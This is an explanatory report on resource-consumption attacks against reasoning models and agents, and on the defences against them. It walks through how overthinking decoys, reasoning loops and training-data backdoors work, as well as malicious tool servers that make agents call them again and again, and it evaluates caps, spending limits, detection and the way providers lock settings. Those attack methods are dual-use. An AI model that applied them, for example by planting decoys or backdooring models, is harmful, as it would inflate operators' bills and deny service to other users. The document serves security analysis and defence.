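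*ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes another attack through the prompt, tested on ten models, three of them commercial. Its best version made the models produce an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, about seven times as many as ordinary questions did. Problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition produced 12,338. An attacker could therefore get almost two thirds as many reasoning tokens by sending difficult math problems, which the provider would struggle to classify as abuse.

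### Reasoning that never finishes

In most of these attacks, the model eventually finishes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish such overthinking from "unbounded drift", in which the model loops and no longer stops normally. It then generates until it reaches its output cap.

RECUR is an attack designed to produce these loops. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RECUR*, track how close a model is to looping with a measure they call recursive entropy:

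recursive entropy = probability of the chosen token / entropy of the prediction for the next one

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. The score is high when the current token has a high probability and few continuations are likely after it. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the next prediction has an entropy of 0.1, the score is 9, while a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 give a score of 0.5. The score tends to fall during ordinary reasoning but rises as a model gets stuck repeating itself.

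The attack begins with a false claim about an easy mathematics problem, which makes the model check a correct answer again and again. The researchers then steer its reasoning towards tokens with high recursive entropy until a loop forms. They shorten the looping trace and turn it into a prompt, because models tend to repeat reasoning that they find in their input. Steering the reasoning requires access to the model's token probabilities, but anyone can send the finished prompt.

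On three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, RECUR made outputs up to 11 times longer and cut the tokens the system could process per second by about 90 per cent. The researchers limited these models to a context of 16,000 tokens. When a model is truly stuck in a loop, the length of its output depends mainly on this limit, so the same weakness would have produced a larger multiple with a higher limit.

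In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to trap a model in a reasoning loop with a single token. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers adjusted one embedding until the model tended to follow each sentence of reasoning with a word such as "Wait" or "But". On 50 school mathematics problems, the attack made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reach the 4,000-token limit every time, up from 2 per cent normally, and raised its average response time from 26 seconds to 103.

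This attack increased the average output from 921 tokens to 4,000, a factor of only 4.3, because the token limit was low. If the loop had continued to a limit of 128,000 tokens, the factor would have been 139.

An attacker can't type an embedding into a chat window, though, and the attack stopped working when the researchers replaced their embedding with the closest real tokens. They solved this by altering the model so that a chosen trigger would carry the harmful embedding. The altered versions of four open models looped in every test when the trigger was present and behaved almost normally without it. In practice, the attack is therefore a backdoor that works only if someone deploys the altered model.

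### Backdoors that lengthen reasoning

Backdoors like the one that made models skip their reasoning can also make a model reason for too long. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six versions of open models on data in which some examples paired a trigger with extremely long reasoning. The trigger was an oddly worded instruction that could pass for a normal request to be careful. An automated process wrote the filler so that it read naturally but contributed nothing to the solution. Poisoning 10 per cent of the examples, the smallest share tested, was enough for the attack to work.

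Reasoning became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, which has easier problems. The attacker chooses the length of the filler, so these increases partly reflect the length the researchers chose.

The attack preserved the final answer mainly in the larger models, though the paper presents it as doing so in general. With the longer filler, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy didn't change on either test, while its reasoning grew 17-fold and 55-fold. The smallest model's accuracy dropped by 37 per cent on MATH-500 and 82 per cent on GSM8K, which a developer would soon notice.

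*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor with adjustable strength. Repeating the trigger makes the model do more rounds of unnecessary checking, so an attacker can choose a slight slowdown that is hard to notice or a larger one. About 20 poisoned examples for each strength were enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model the pattern.

Across five models and three tests, one or two triggers made outputs about 2.2 to 5.8 times as long as those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy usually rose, so users would have no reason to complain about the answers. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 64 per cent of problems correctly with two triggers, compared with 28 per cent for the clean version. The extra checking probably caught real mistakes. But even the longest average output was below 900 tokens, so the attack would add only about three cents per request at GPT-6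 Astra's prices.

### Moving the cost outside the trace

An attack can also raise costs without making the model think longer, for example by making an agent call a tool over and over. The output cap limits each response separately, so an agent that makes n calls can generate up to n times that cap.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attack by someone who controls a tool server, a program that provides an outside function to agents. After the first call, the server withholds its result, presents the task as unfinished, and asks the agent to call again, each time including long, pointless text. After several rounds it returns the correct result, and the agent completes the user's task. To the agent, every step looks like part of the tool's normal procedure.

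The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on the BFCL tasks, where average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest was 65.5-fold, for a 32-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. As with OverThink, the multiplier depends heavily on how much the model normally writes. The ByteDance model wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, more than Mistral Large, but it also normally wrote far more.

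The bill wouldn't rise 658-fold, because that figure covers only output tokens. If the original request also had 1,000 input tokens, it would cost about $0.014 before the attack and $2.87 after it at GPT-6 Astra's prices, a 200-fold rise. The true cost would be higher, since each new call resends the growing conversation.

The attack worked and the agent still completed the task in 76 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model and test. Without the attack, agents completed 84 to 100 per cent of tasks, so most answers stayed correct under attack, but some tasks failed.

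Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on other users by running harmless requests on the same hardware. Their processing speed fell by about half on average, and by 65 per cent in the worst case. The attacked requests occupied 35 to 74 per cent of the memory used to store conversations in progress, up from typically less than 1 per cent. The team ran these tests in a simulator, with simple tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (2026) extends the idea to agents running on OpenClaw, and notes that existing tests rarely measure resource use separately from whether the task was finished, whether the answer was correct and whether the user could see anything wrong.

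FragToken makes the same visible text cost more. A model can often write a word as one token or as several shorter ones that join to form the same letters. Models normally use the standard, efficient version because they saw it in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, fine-tuned four models to prefer the fragmented one, and measured the inflation as

token inflation ratio = tokens generated / tokens the standard version of the same text needs

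Breaking all the text into the smallest pieces gave Llama-3.1-8B a ratio of 4.11, but its average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.9 to 72.4 per cent. The final method breaks up only some of the text and keeps common letter combinations together. It produced average ratios of 1.99 to 2.46. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on three of the models and rose on the fourth. On mathematics, where the inflation was lowest, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points.

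In a separate test on 50 ordinary requests, the altered Llama model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long. Its visible answers were about 10 per cent shorter, so someone reading them would have no reason to suspect anything.

FragToken's doubling is smaller than the increases from the other attacks, but it needs no trigger and affects every request. By the formula for partial attacks, an attack that causes a twentyfold increase would have to reach more than 5 per cent of requests to do as much damage. The main obstacle for the attacker, who might be an outside contractor, is getting access to fine-tune the model before the victim deploys it.

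The method also combines with attacks that lengthen the text. When simply instructed to be verbose, the original model produced 887 tokens and the altered one produced 2,020. All four FragToken models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and don't write a reasoning trace. If the method worked on a reasoning model, it could in principle double the number of tokens in a trace that another attack had already lengthened.

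### How the methods compare

The table lists each method's requirements and measured effects. The multipliers come from different models, tasks and output limits, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Measured inflation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | To plant text that the model reads | 1–46× reasoning tokens | Usually correct |
| Automated search | To send prompts | 1.3–25× average output | Often no correct answer exists |
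| ReasoningBomb | To send prompts | About 7× reasoning tokens | Answers the attacker's own question |
| RECUR | Token probabilities to build it, then only a prompt | Up to 11× output | None if the model loops |
| Deadlock | To alter the model and send a trigger | Up to the output limit | None |
| BadThink | To poison training data and send a trigger | 7–64× reasoning | Correct mainly on larger models |
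| BadReasoner | To alter the model and send a trigger | 2.2–5.8× output | Usually as accurate or better |
| Tool-call chains | To control a tool server | 65–658× output tokens | Mostly correct |
| FragToken | To fine-tune the model before delivery | 2.0–2.5× on every request | Nearly as accurate |

Head-to-head tests are not much more reliable, because researchers tend to find that rival attacks hardly work, and each attack does best in the setting it was designed for. Kumar and colleagues measured an increase of only 1.12 times for ReasoningBomb on o1. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink more than doubled the reasoning in only 20 per cent of runs, compared with 94 per cent for BadThink. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OverThink raised Llama-3.3-70B's output only from 260 tokens to 389, but Llama is not a reasoning model, and the team put the decoy in the user's question instead of in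 retrieved material.

For an attacker targeting a particular operator, access probably matters more than the multiplier. Planting text in a public web page is far easier than getting a company to deploy an altered model, but many agents have to read the page. If each poisoned request adds $0.35, causing $10,000 of damage takes about 29,000 requests. A malicious tool server that adds $2.86 per request needs only about 3,500, but the operator must first connect its agents to that server.

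### From experiments to real services

The attacks worked in experiments, some of them on commercial models and widely used coding agents, but these results don't show how often anyone uses such attacks. The researchers chose the questions and made sure that the model would read the planted text, while a real attacker would need a search engine or an agent to select the page containing that text. Operators may also have spending limits or monitoring that the experiments left out.

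None of the research described here documents an overthinking attack by a real attacker on a live service. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effects of excess demand with the launch of DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic from ordinary users and the unexpectedly large amount of computation needed for the model's reasoning caused outages.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried this kind of attack. A successful attack leaves the operator with correct answers and a higher bill, and harder questions, more users or a change of model could just as easily explain the increase.

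## Detecting and capping excess reasoning

Content filters miss most overthinking attacks, so operators have to limit the model's output and cost, monitor for unusual usage, or process the input before it triggers the extra reasoning.

### Output caps

An output cap limits the loss on a single response to the cap multiplied by the output price. For a cap of 25,000 tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices, that is $1.25. The limit holds for any attack and helps most against loops.

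Any cap high enough to leave room for real work is also too high to stop most overthinking attacks. The strongest OverThink decoys made GPT-5 use about 15,500 reasoning tokens, and ReasoningBomb made its targets use about 19,300. Both figures are below the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggests reserving at first. A typical attacked response would finish normally under a cap of that size, and the only sign to the operator would be a higher bill.

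With a lower cap, an attack meant to raise costs can also cause a denial of service. Under attack, o1 averaged 7,150 reasoning tokens on FreshQA questions, which would cost about $0.36 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, many of those responses would stop before the model wrote any visible text. The user would get no answer, and the operator would still pay $0.25 for the reasoning. If the software retried the request and failed again, the total would be $0.50, more than the average of about $0.36 without the cap.

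OpenAI marks a response that hits the output cap as incomplete and gives the cap as the reason, so the operator can tell when this has happened. Retrying without the retrieved page would make more sense than repeating the request unchanged, though the model might then lack information it needs.

Excess reasoning can also take up space in later turns of a conversation, because GPT-5.6 models by default carry available reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. A developer can restrict the model to reasoning from the current turn, but the model may then lose useful work on long tasks.

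### Limits on requests, tokens and money

Many services limit how many requests a user can send, but this does little against overthinking because requests vary so much in cost. For example, if a user sent all 100 requests allowed in a day, they would cost $5 at GPT-6 Astra's prices if each used 1,000 output tokens, but $640 if each used 128,000.

Limiting tokens is better, but a limit on total tokens can miss a large rise in cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the usage of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low effort, output made up only 3.6 per cent of the tokens but 53.6 per cent of the spending. Cached input, repeated text that the provider processes at a discount, made up 89.9 per cent of the tokens and 26.8 per cent of the spending. If an attack multiplied the output by ten and changed nothing else, total tokens would rise by about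 32 per cent while the bill rose almost sixfold. In practice, total tokens would rise further because the agent would send some of the extra output back as input on its next call, but a limit set at twice normal usage might still never trigger.

A limit on money spent avoids this problem and also works across models. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared costs in 336 pairings of models and tasks, and in roughly a third of them the model with the lower token price cost more.

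The main difficulty with a money limit is that a request's cost isn't known until it finishes, so a balance check before each new request leaves out the cost of those still in progress. Fifty simultaneous requests could each use 128,000 tokens and together overshoot the limit by up to $320. The operator could instead set aside the maximum cost of every request before it runs, but then a session with a $10 budget could run only one such request at a time.

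The effect of a limit also depends on whose usage it covers. A per-user limit works against someone who uses one account to send prompts that trigger long reasoning, but not against someone with hundreds of accounts. If an attacker plants a decoy in text the model reads, the extra reasoning counts against the victim's allowance, and the victim is locked out when it runs out. A per-session limit confines the damage to one task.

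Agents also need a limit on the whole chain of calls because, as tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) points out, limits on each step don't bound the total. Thirty calls capped at 25,000 tokens each can produce 750,000 output tokens, or $37.50 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. A limit on the number of calls would cut off malicious tool servers that repeatedly prompt an agent to call again, but it can't be very tight. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28.4 model calls on ordinary coding tasks at its xhigh effort level, so a limit of ten would stop much legitimate work.

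*Stealthy Tool Chain Amplification*, an entry in Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue, recommends strict limits on tool calls and on tokens per session. It says these limits bound the worst case but neither detect the attack nor completely prevent it. It also recommends connecting agents only to vetted tools, which addresses the cause but rules out many useful services.

Spending limits also cap losses when someone steals a customer's credentials, which defences that inspect text, such as filters on prompts or web pages, cannot do. According to tianpan.co, a Gemini API key that leaked in March 2026 led to a bill of $82,000 in 48 hours, though this figure is second-hand.

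### Telling an attack from ordinary variation

An operator who wants to detect attacks as well as limit them could raise an alarm whenever reasoning is several times longer than usual, but this could cause false alarms because reasoning length varies a great deal even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues found that the number of thinking tokens could differ by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs of the same query.

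Suppose repeated runs of one query use between 1,000 and 9,700 tokens. If most runs use close to 1,000, the longest is about 9.7 times the usual length. That would trigger an alarm with a threshold of five times the usual length, even without an attack, but fall just short of a threshold of ten. If the usual length is nearer 3,100 tokens, the longest run is about three times that and triggers neither alarm. The 9.7 ratio is also a maximum, so most queries probably vary less. A threshold of five will therefore produce some false alarms, and raising it to ten should remove most of them.

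Raising the threshold also lets more attacks through. Kumar and colleagues tested a general OverThink decoy on 45 combinations of model and task. On average, the decoy made reasoning more than five times as long in 31 combinations, but more than ten times as long in only 15. An alarm set at ten times the normal length would miss the average attacked response in the other 30, even if the operator knew the exact normal length for each model and task.

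The problem is worse in coding agents. Reasoning rose by a factor of 3.9 to 4.3 in Codex and 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, depending on the type of file that held the decoy, so an alarm set at five times would have missed the average attack on either agent. In OpenCode, reasoning rose by a factor of 10.1 to 12.7, enough to set off both alarms.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the alarm catches 70 of those but also flags 1 per cent of normal requests. Of its 169 alarms a day, 99 will be false. Blocking every flagged request would therefore block more normal requests than attacks.

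A separate baseline for each task helps detect excess reasoning, because some tasks normally need far more reasoning than others. GPT-5 normally averages about 150 reasoning tokens on SQuAD's short factual questions and 1,140 on puzzles about assigning people to teams. A single alarm for both tasks, set at five times the SQuAD average (750 tokens), would flag the average team puzzle. If it were set at five times the team-puzzle average (5,700 tokens), it would miss the average attack on SQuAD, which reaches only 2,940.

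If each task has its own baseline, an alarm set at five times normal easily catches the SQuAD attack. On the team puzzles, attacked reasoning averages 6,180 tokens, only 5.4 times normal, so ordinary variation would push many attacked responses below the threshold. Per-task baselines therefore work best for short, predictable jobs. They help little with tasks that already need a lot of reasoning, and they don't address the 9.7-fold variation, which occurs within a single query. A general chatbot also has no fixed list of tasks, and a new model or effort level makes the old baselines unreliable.

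Averaging reasoning length over many requests would probably work better than judging requests one at a time. Random variation mostly cancels out in an average, but a decoy in a web page lengthens the reasoning for nearly every request that includes the page. An operator could compare the averages for different sources and investigate any that are unusually high. Kumar and colleagues don't test this method, which would find a poisoned page only after several victims had read it.

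An alarm doesn't show whether an attack or a malfunction set it off either. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens on one benchmark, while the version with reasoning generated 48,000. The version without reasoning probably got stuck in a loop or failed to stop. An operator would want to know about such a malfunction too, but would have missed this one by counting only reasoning tokens.

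### Filtering, rewriting and caching

Kumar and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, and none flagged the decoys. A planning problem in a web page contains no forbidden request or garbled text, so it lacks the usual signs of a jailbreak.

The researchers then changed the retrieved text before the reasoning model saw it. In one test, GPT-4o removed everything it judged irrelevant to the user's question. In the other, a model paraphrased the text to break up the decoy. Both tests used multi-step puzzles. Without an attack, the reasoning model averaged 540 reasoning tokens and 60 per cent accuracy on these puzzles.

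| Defence | General decoy | Decoy tailored to the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 tokens, 100% accuracy | Not given |
| Filtering | 3,030 tokens, 0% | 450 tokens, 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 tokens, 50% | 820 tokens, 40% |

Filtering failed against the general decoy. Reasoning stayed nearly as long as with no defence, and the answers were entirely about the decoy, which suggests that the filter kept the decoy and discarded the material needed to answer the question. Filtering did remove the tailored decoy, but it also removed useful facts, which halved accuracy. The paper gives the resulting accuracy as 40 per cent in its text and 30 per cent in its table. An attacker who expects filtering can therefore use a tailored decoy to make the answers worse, even though the attack fails to lengthen the reasoning.

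Paraphrasing seems to work better than the researchers suggest when they call existing defences largely ineffective. It stopped the general decoy completely and cut reasoning under the tailored one to 1.5 times the normal amount, although accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower than without an attack. The accuracy figures deserve little trust, however, because every one is a multiple of 10, as it would be in a test with only ten questions, and accuracy supposedly rose from 60 to 100 per cent with the decoy and no defence. The table also has no results for filtering or paraphrasing clean text, so it doesn't show how either defence would affect normal use.

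An operator would have to pay for the second model on every request, including those not under attack. If cleaning a page costs $0.01 and prevents $0.33 of extra reasoning, cleaning saves money only when more than about 3 per cent of requests are under attack. A cheap filter applied only to unfamiliar sources might be worthwhile at lower attack rates.

If a thousand people ask the same question about a poisoned page, an operator that caches answers can pay for the long reasoning once and reuse the result. This works only when questions repeat, the page rarely changes and the answer contains nothing personal, so it suits a public help desk far better than a coding agent. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of defences includes no results for caching answers. Providers also use "caching" to mean the cheaper processing of repeated input, which does not change the amount of reasoning.

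### Making the model stop sooner

Researchers have developed many ways to shorten reasoning, mostly to save money on ordinary requests. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes methods that reward a model in training for keeping to a budget, stop it from rechecking its work once it is certain enough, or give harder questions more tokens. Few of these methods are designed to withstand an attacker, and the survey calls dedicated defences against endless reasoning "scarce".

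Methods that limit excess reasoning on ordinary requests may not work against attacks. A system that gives more tokens to harder problems could give them to the decoy problem, because it is hard. A system that stops when the model is certain may have to wait until the model has solved the decoy. Loops are easier to detect because they repeat. The survey cites RecurrentDetector, which halts generation when it finds repeating patterns in a model's activations. It would not catch a decoy, since the model makes real progress on the problem.

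Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an attacker could have written. A question about the year of the first human landing on Mars needs little reasoning, whatever the retrieved page contains. The idea is promising for factual questions but untested, and it would work poorly for a request to fix a program, where the difficulty depends on the code. They also suggest monitoring the reasoning trace for unrelated work, though providers often hide the trace from operators.

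Any method that shortens reasoning can reduce accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the extreme step of turning thinking off cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average token count from 8,728 to 1,943 and its accuracy from 77.1 to 53.0 per cent. The paper argues that much of the extra reasoning may be redundant. If so, a more selective method could save tokens without losing accuracy. But a small average loss of accuracy on normal requests wouldn't show how well the method works on a decoy designed to prolong the model's reasoning.

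### OWASP's advice and the evidence for it

The best-known security guidance on this problem comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list for applications built on language models in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now emphasises that attackers can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. The ranking is based three quarters on expert votes and one quarter on incident data, so it reflects practitioners' concern more than the frequency of attacks.

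OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommended limiting the number of requests from each source. According to Invicti's summary, the 2026 version no longer treats this as sufficient and adds cost controls that account for tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which automatically stop an agent when its usage becomes abnormal. Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, gives similar advice and also recommends timeouts and limits on how many operations run at once.

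Very little of this advice is backed by test results. Spending caps and token limits need the least testing because they fix the maximum loss, as long as the software enforces them, but it is unknown how many legitimate tasks they would interrupt at a given setting. Given the measured variation in reasoning, circuit breakers and anomaly detection will probably raise many false alarms and miss many attacks if they evaluate one request at a time.

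The 2025 entry also recommends limiting input size, but no reasonable limit would separate FreshQA inputs containing OverThink's general decoy from those without it. The decoy lengthened the average input to o1 from 7,270 tokens to 7,600, an increase of less than 5 per cent, and added about 6,600 tokens of reasoning.

Another of its recommendations, that a system under heavy load should keep working with reduced functions, could create a new risk. The obvious way to reduce functions is to turn thinking off, lower the effort level or switch to a cheaper model. An attacker could then send requests that take a lot of compute to push the system into a setting where jailbreaks or prompt injections are more likely to succeed. Operators who plan to save money this way should test the cheaper setting against those attacks too.

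## How providers restrict and secure the settings

The provider of a hosted model decides which thinking modes and effort levels users can select. By late 2026, the three largest Western providers had removed the option to turn thinking off from their strongest models but kept it on some cheaper, faster ones.

| Models | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
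| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at low, medium and high effort |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before it first responds, at low, medium and high effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen | No; the lowest level is low |

Anthropic and OpenAI return an error when a request tries to turn off thinking on a model that doesn't allow it. This is safer than silently running the request in another mode, because the developer finds out at once. Google Cloud's guide states that developers can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud has dropped "minimal", the level closest to no thinking. *Berpikir*, an Indonesian version of the guide that covers more models, lists an extra top level, xhigh, for Hydrogen.

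None of the three companies' guides to these settings gives safety as the reason for removing the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the missing "none" value as a limitation and tells developers to use "low" instead. The guides present effort as a trade-off between quality, speed and cost, so the companies may have decided that their best models work better with reasoning.

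The interface sometimes limits which mode a developer can use. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, only when reasoning effort is set to "none". A developer who hasn't moved an agent to the newer interface therefore has to run it without reasoning.

### Whether always-on thinking is safer

If the model itself stays the same, removing a setting can't help someone attempting a jailbreak, because it only takes away an option. How much it hinders them depends on which setting the provider removes. In the Qwen3.5-4B tests, making thinking compulsory would have removed the safer mode, thinking-off, and lowered the success rate of an attacker who tries both modes by only about 5 percentage points. Removing the thinking-on mode would have lowered it by about 25 points.

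Compulsory thinking could make some customers more vulnerable to prompt injection. Without safeguards, thinking made Claude Opus 4.8 harder to hijack in coding but easier to hijack in the browser, so an operator running only browser agents would have benefited from being able to turn thinking off. The difference between modes was smaller in Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Outsiders can't measure it in Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra because thinking can't be turned off in either model.

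Even a model with always-on thinking may not think on every request. According to Anthropic, Claude can skip thinking at any effort level on follow-up requests that only process tool results. Prompt injections often arrive in tool results, so Claude may process one without thinking. Google Cloud also cautions that Gemini may answer some requests without thinking, whatever level the developer sets.

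A better argument for always-on thinking is that it leaves fewer configurations to train, test and monitor. Opus 5.5 has five, one for each effort level, and Haiku 5.5 has eight. Having fewer configurations makes weaknesses easier to find and fix, but it doesn't by itself make attacks fail more often.

### Removing settings and limiting their range

Removing the "none" setting, which turns reasoning off, mostly affects developers who need fast responses. OpenAI lists voice applications, quick information retrieval and classification as common uses for it. Some of those developers will move to a cheaper model that still offers the setting. That could leave them more exposed to attack, because the weaker GPT-5.6 models were far easier to hijack than Sol, the strongest.

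A provider can also set a minimum reasoning level, as Google does with Gemini 4, whose lowest setting is "low". This blocks attacks that depend on the model reasoning very little, but raising the minimum further might add little protection. Higher effort made GPT-5.6 Terra only slightly harder to hijack, and every customer would have to pay for the extra reasoning.

Anthropic bans turning thinking off only at the xhigh and max effort levels. This rules out two unusual combinations, in which Claude would put a lot of effort into text and tool calls without thinking first. An attacker who chooses a lower effort level can still turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5.

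A ceiling on effort mainly limits spending. Anthropic lets administrators of its Enterprise plan turn off a model or effort level for particular roles, so a company could keep most of its staff from using the max level. This somewhat reduces performance on hard tasks, and a decoy can still lengthen the reasoning at the remaining levels. An output cap cuts off the output without changing how much thinking the model allocates, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

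### Reserving settings for trusted accounts

Providers already reserve some features for certain customers. OpenAI, citing safe deployment, may require organisations to verify themselves before they can see reasoning summaries from its latest models. A provider could restrict thinking modes the same way, for example by offering the "none" setting only to verified companies that need quick responses.

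Special versions of models don't currently differ in which thinking or effort levels they offer. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have different safeguards, but both have all five effort levels. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a "Cyber Permissive" version, whose name suggests looser limits on security work. It has the same three thinking levels as the ordinary version but defaults to high instead of medium.

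Verification would make it harder for someone with many disposable accounts to try a jailbreak in every mode. It would also delay honest developers, and small ones might not qualify. It does nothing against prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches an agent that is already running on a trusted customer's account. Anyone who stole an API key would also get whatever settings its owner had.

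### Accepting changes only from the developer

When text in the prompt turns thinking on or off, as in Qwen3, anyone who can add text to the right part of the prompt might be able to change the setting. Commercial APIs avoid this by making effort a separate field in the request.

Developers can now also change the effort level partway through a conversation. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a message to Claude that contains no text, only a new effort level. The developer's software gives this message the system role. OpenAI has a similar item called a configuration update. Text on a web page can't create either one unless the developer's software treats that text as part of the request's structure.

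This blocks attacks that try to change the setting itself, with little burden on developers. It may also make developers less reliant on wording to adjust how much a model thinks. Anthropic's older guidance recommended adding a sentence to a message when a single turn needed more or less thinking, because changing the effort level meant reprocessing cached text that would otherwise be billed at a discount. The new messages change the level and keep the cache.

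Services between the developer and the provider also need to restrict which settings they pass on. According to Browser Use's *Thinking levels*, version 4 of its agent service forwards only the model parameters on an approved list. Without such a list, an application that copies settings from a user's request could let the user choose a mode that the developer never meant to offer.

OpenAI's responses still report the effort level from the original request after an update changes it, which makes monitoring harder. If a conversation starts at low and an update raises it to high, a log of reported levels will show low throughout. An operator investigating a jump in costs or a successful attack would also need a record of the updates.

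### Keeping reasoning opaque and tied to its model

Some models reuse reasoning from earlier turns, and letting callers edit that reasoning would be dangerous. OpenAI therefore returns reasoning as an item that the caller can pass back but not read. When OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, the item contains the reasoning in encrypted form. Google attaches an encrypted signature to each step of Gemini's thinking, even when the model did hardly any.

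OpenAI also discards reasoning items if certain things change between requests. It describes these removals as safeguards against distillation, the copying of a model's abilities. They should also hinder some attempts to tamper with reasoning. OpenAI doesn't claim the benefits in the table's right-hand column, which are inferred.

| Change that makes OpenAI discard the reasoning | Attack this should hinder |
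|---|---|
| A switch to another model family, or to a less capable model in the same family | Using one model's reasoning to steer another |
| A switch to another organisation | Reusing reasoning from someone else's account |
| A different end-user identifier (GPT-6.2 and later) | Moving reasoning between users of one application |
| New or edited content before the reasoning (GPT-6.2 and later) | Moving reasoning about a harmless request into a harmful conversation |

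Deleting whole items from the conversation doesn't by itself trigger the check on earlier content, so a model could receive its old reasoning without some of the material that led to it.

These rules inconvenience developers who edit conversation histories. For example, an application that shortens an old tool result to save space loses any reasoning that came after it. OpenAI includes the reason for each removal in the response, which helps developers find such mistakes. Opaque reasoning also prevents an operator from checking the full trace for decoys or excuses to comply.

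Safety may also suffer. If a model works out in one turn that a document contains a prompt injection, and the application then switches to a less capable model, the new model has to read the document without the earlier reasoning. It is probably also easier to fool to begin with. This follows from OpenAI's rules but is untested.

Nor does hiding real reasoning stop an attacker from writing fake reasoning in the prompt, as the attacks on o4-mini showed.

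### Running the same safeguards in every mode

External safeguards can protect a model whichever setting the attacker chooses, so they should make the choice matter less. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's probes reduced the gap between thinking on and off from 10.4 to 2.0 percentage points in coding, and safeguards reduced it from 13.7 to 0.5 points in the browser.

The same safeguards can protect a model better in one thinking mode than in another. For Sonnet 4.6 in the browser, the gap between modes grew from 3.4 points without safeguards to 11.1 with them, because the safeguards stopped more of the attacks when thinking was off. Probes read a model's internal activations, which may differ after long reasoning, so a provider can't assume that a probe validated in one mode will work as well in another.

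OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend, and raises alerts when necessary. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it doesn't delay the response, but an alert may come after an agent has already sent a message or deleted a file.

Safeguards also flag some legitimate work. They do little to limit costs, because the detectors that missed OverThink's decoys would miss them in every thinking mode.

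### What wording can still change

Even with the thinking mode or effort level locked, the wording of a prompt can still influence how much a model reasons. Anthropic's guidance on such wording predates Opus 5.5, and the same sentences may have less effect on that model. But Opus 5.5 still uses adaptive thinking, which adjusts the amount of reasoning to each request.

Users can exploit this by asking the model to answer at once or by making a request look simple. The result is unpredictable because an instruction not to reason can make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it keeps reasoning. A defender who checked only whether the model reasoned would miss the change.

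Documents are a harder problem because an agent has to read them to do its job. A decoy problem in a document can lengthen reasoning without giving any instruction, and text that makes a task look routine might shorten it. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skill files and other files, and strongly recommends that developers audit any files the model can read. The warning covers instructions in general, and it seems likely that some of these could also affect how much the model reasons, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

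An operator who compares reasoning lengths across sources to find decoys can also watch for this by checking any source that often leads to no reasoning.

A provider could go further and enforce a minimum amount of reasoning in software, perhaps only before an agent takes a risky action. Judging by the experiments that forced open models to think for longer, a minimum would probably help more against injections than against jailbreaks. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a 500-token minimum on 10,000 requests would add at most $250, and less if most requests already use 500 or more tokens.

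### A release test that covers every setting

Before releasing a model, a provider needs to know its attack success rate in the setting an attacker would choose. With two thinking modes, five effort levels and three types of attack (jailbreaks, prompt injections and overthinking attacks), there are 30 combinations.

Restrictions reduce the number of combinations. Haiku 5.5 has eight valid configurations and so 24 combinations, while Opus 5.5 has five configurations and 15 combinations. Other controls increase the number. OpenAI offers GPT-6 models in a standard mode and a "pro" mode that does more work on each request. GPT-6.1 Terra has six reasoning levels, including "none", so if every level works in both modes, it has 12 configurations and 36 combinations.

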